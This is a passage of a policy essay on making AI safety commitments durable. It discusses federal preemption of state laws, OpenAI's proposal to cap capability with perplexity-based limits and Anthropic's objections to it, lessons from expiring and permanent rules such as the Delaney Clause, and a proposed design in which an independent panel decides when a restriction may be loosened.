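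None of the bills would override stronger state laws, which is a recent change. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered a June draft by Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte, and Obernolte's July version of the FRONTIER Act promised uniform national standards, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Keeping state laws makes safety rules more durable, because opponents have to win in Washington and in each state. SB 53 gives way wherever federal law overrides it, so a weak national law could remove it without a vote in California. Anthropic has argued that Congress should override state laws only if the federal law is at least as rigorous, and only on the specific subjects it covers.

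The White House is also acting without a new law. Its SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. A deadline set this way is quick to impose, but a president can drop it just as quickly.

### OpenAI's proposed limits

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a different approach in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" (quoted in Downes, 2026, *People must remain in control of the future*). Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each limit. Altman added that the limits could rise as safety measures and human abilities improved, according to Landymore (2026) in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*.

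OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, as one of the measures. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's uncertainty about the next word is, on average, equivalent to a choice among ten equally likely words, so lower perplexity means better prediction. Each company would promise not to go below a certain perplexity until it had reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring its models.

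A threshold based on a measured score leaves less to argue about. Anthropic gave up its old thresholds partly because it couldn't tell whether its models had crossed them. Researchers can also use the score to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), publishing the company's own figures and offering to work on shared measures. But he objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, because it ignores reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. He also thinks developers could easily game it. And a limit on pretraining alone would push them to put more effort into reinforcement learning, so models could keep getting more capable within the limit.

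These are strong objections to using perplexity alone, but Pachocki had proposed it alongside other measurements. A bigger problem for durability is who would decide when a limit can rise. Downes dismisses the proposal as a fancy way of setting no limits at all. He is probably right if each company decides for itself, since the Fed also dismantled most of its limit on banks' securities business by raising it in steps. His criticism is too harsh if an outside body has to agree that the safeguards are good enough.

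### Rules that lapse and rules that stay

Some safety rules expire unless legislators renew them, and others stay in force until legislators repeal them. Veto points, the stages at which a bill can be blocked, help whichever side benefits if no bill passes. Defenders of a permanent rule only have to block a repeal, while opponents of a rule with an expiry date only have to block its renewal.

In 1994 Congress banned the manufacture of many semi-automatic "assault weapons" for ten years. The ban expired in September 2004 because Congress didn't vote to extend it. Repealing a permanent ban would have been much harder for gun-rights supporters, because they would have needed a majority in both houses and the president's signature. Temporary rules can last a long time, as Switzerland's moratorium on genetically modified crops and the American bar on edited embryos have, but they need enough support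 to be renewed each time they're due to expire. Permanent rules can last because nobody tries to repeal them, which Zach Freitas-Groff thinks explains much of the persistence he found.

An expiry date forces somebody to look at the evidence, and it can make a restriction easier to pass. SB 53 has no expiry date but requires yearly advice on its definitions. This provides some of the same benefit without the risk of the rule lapsing, because the rule continues even if legislators ignore the advice.

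Expiry dates are better suited to exemptions. According to Roll Call's headline, the June draft would override state laws for three years. If Congress then did nothing, the states would regain their powers, so delay would favour the stricter rules.

### The case against making rules last

A rule that is hard to remove is also hard to correct. The Delaney Clause, which Congress passed in 1958, forbids food additives that cause cancer in people or animals, whatever the dose. This seemed prudent when scientists could detect only fairly large amounts of a chemical and knew little about how cancer starts. But their instruments improved, and they learned that some chemicals cause tumours in rats through processes that don't occur in people.

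Congress has had to work around its own rule, stopping the FDA from banning the sweetener saccharin in 1977 and exempting pesticide residues from the clause in 1996. The clause still applies to other additives. In January 2025 the FDA withdrew its approval for Red No. 3, a food dye, because it caused cancer in male rats. The agency said the dye causes cancer in rats in a way that doesn't happen in humans, but the law still required it to withdraw approval.

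AI rules could go out of date much faster. The policy writer Dean Ball argues, according to Gallagher, that the technology is changing too quickly for officials to define the best standards, so SB 53's lack of detailed requirements may be a strength. Anthropic likewise warned against locking in technical methods that may not make sense later. Both have a point. If a 2023 law had required particular tests of biological knowledge, companies would now have to run tests that most of Anthropic's models pass and from which Anthropic no longer learns much about the danger.

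Making a commitment hard to reverse can also lead people to agree to less. Walmart and Gap stayed out of the Bangladesh accord because it was binding, and Anthropic gave California a thinner document than the one it could change at will. The political scientists Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner argued that trade agreements last longer when they include escape clauses, because governments are more willing to join and can deal with a crisis without leaving. They also argued that governments must give something up to use the clause, or they will use it all the time.

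### Making evidence count for more than pressure

Since some restrictions deserve to end, a good commitment should be harder to loosen when the company is losing money than when the danger turns out to be smaller than expected. A developer could write this into its policy in four parts.

A lasting safety commitment would name in advance the evidence that would justify loosening each restriction. For a limit on an AI model's hacking skills, this might be a trial in which outside experts, given a month and full access, failed to get past the safeguards. India's halt on Bt brinjal, a genetically modified eggplant, shows what to avoid. It was to last until the public was satisfied that the crop was safe, and nobody can test whether that condition has been met.

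A panel that the company does not appoint, with guaranteed funding, would judge from the evidence whether the danger had fallen or the safeguards worked. If the panel found that either was true, the company could loosen the restriction at once. If not, the company could still loosen it, but would first have to wait 90 days, publish the panel's reasons and forfeit part of a bond. The company could tighten a restriction without permission. It could loosen one in response to a rival's conduct only by meeting the same three conditions, because a rival's product launch is not evidence that the company's own model is safe.

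The policy would also describe how a withdrawn model could return in stages. The model might go first to vetted testers, then to customers who accept close monitoring, and finally to everyone. It would be tested before each stage and automatically returned to the previous one if it failed. The FDA's conditions on returned medicines serve a similar purpose. Allowing a restricted return lowers C, because a company that can earn something from a restricted model has less reason to abandon the restriction. The stages and tests have to be fixed beforehand, or the company can replace them with easier ones later.

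This design has drawbacks. A cautious panel could keep a harmless model off the market for months, and a panel that relied on the company for information could miss a dangerous one. The design also can't do much about competitors who have promised nothing. Under these rules, Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026 would have had to take the slow route, because the company had not learned that the danger was smaller. The rewrite would probably still have gone ahead, but staff, customers and legislators would have had 90 days to object while the old promise was in force.
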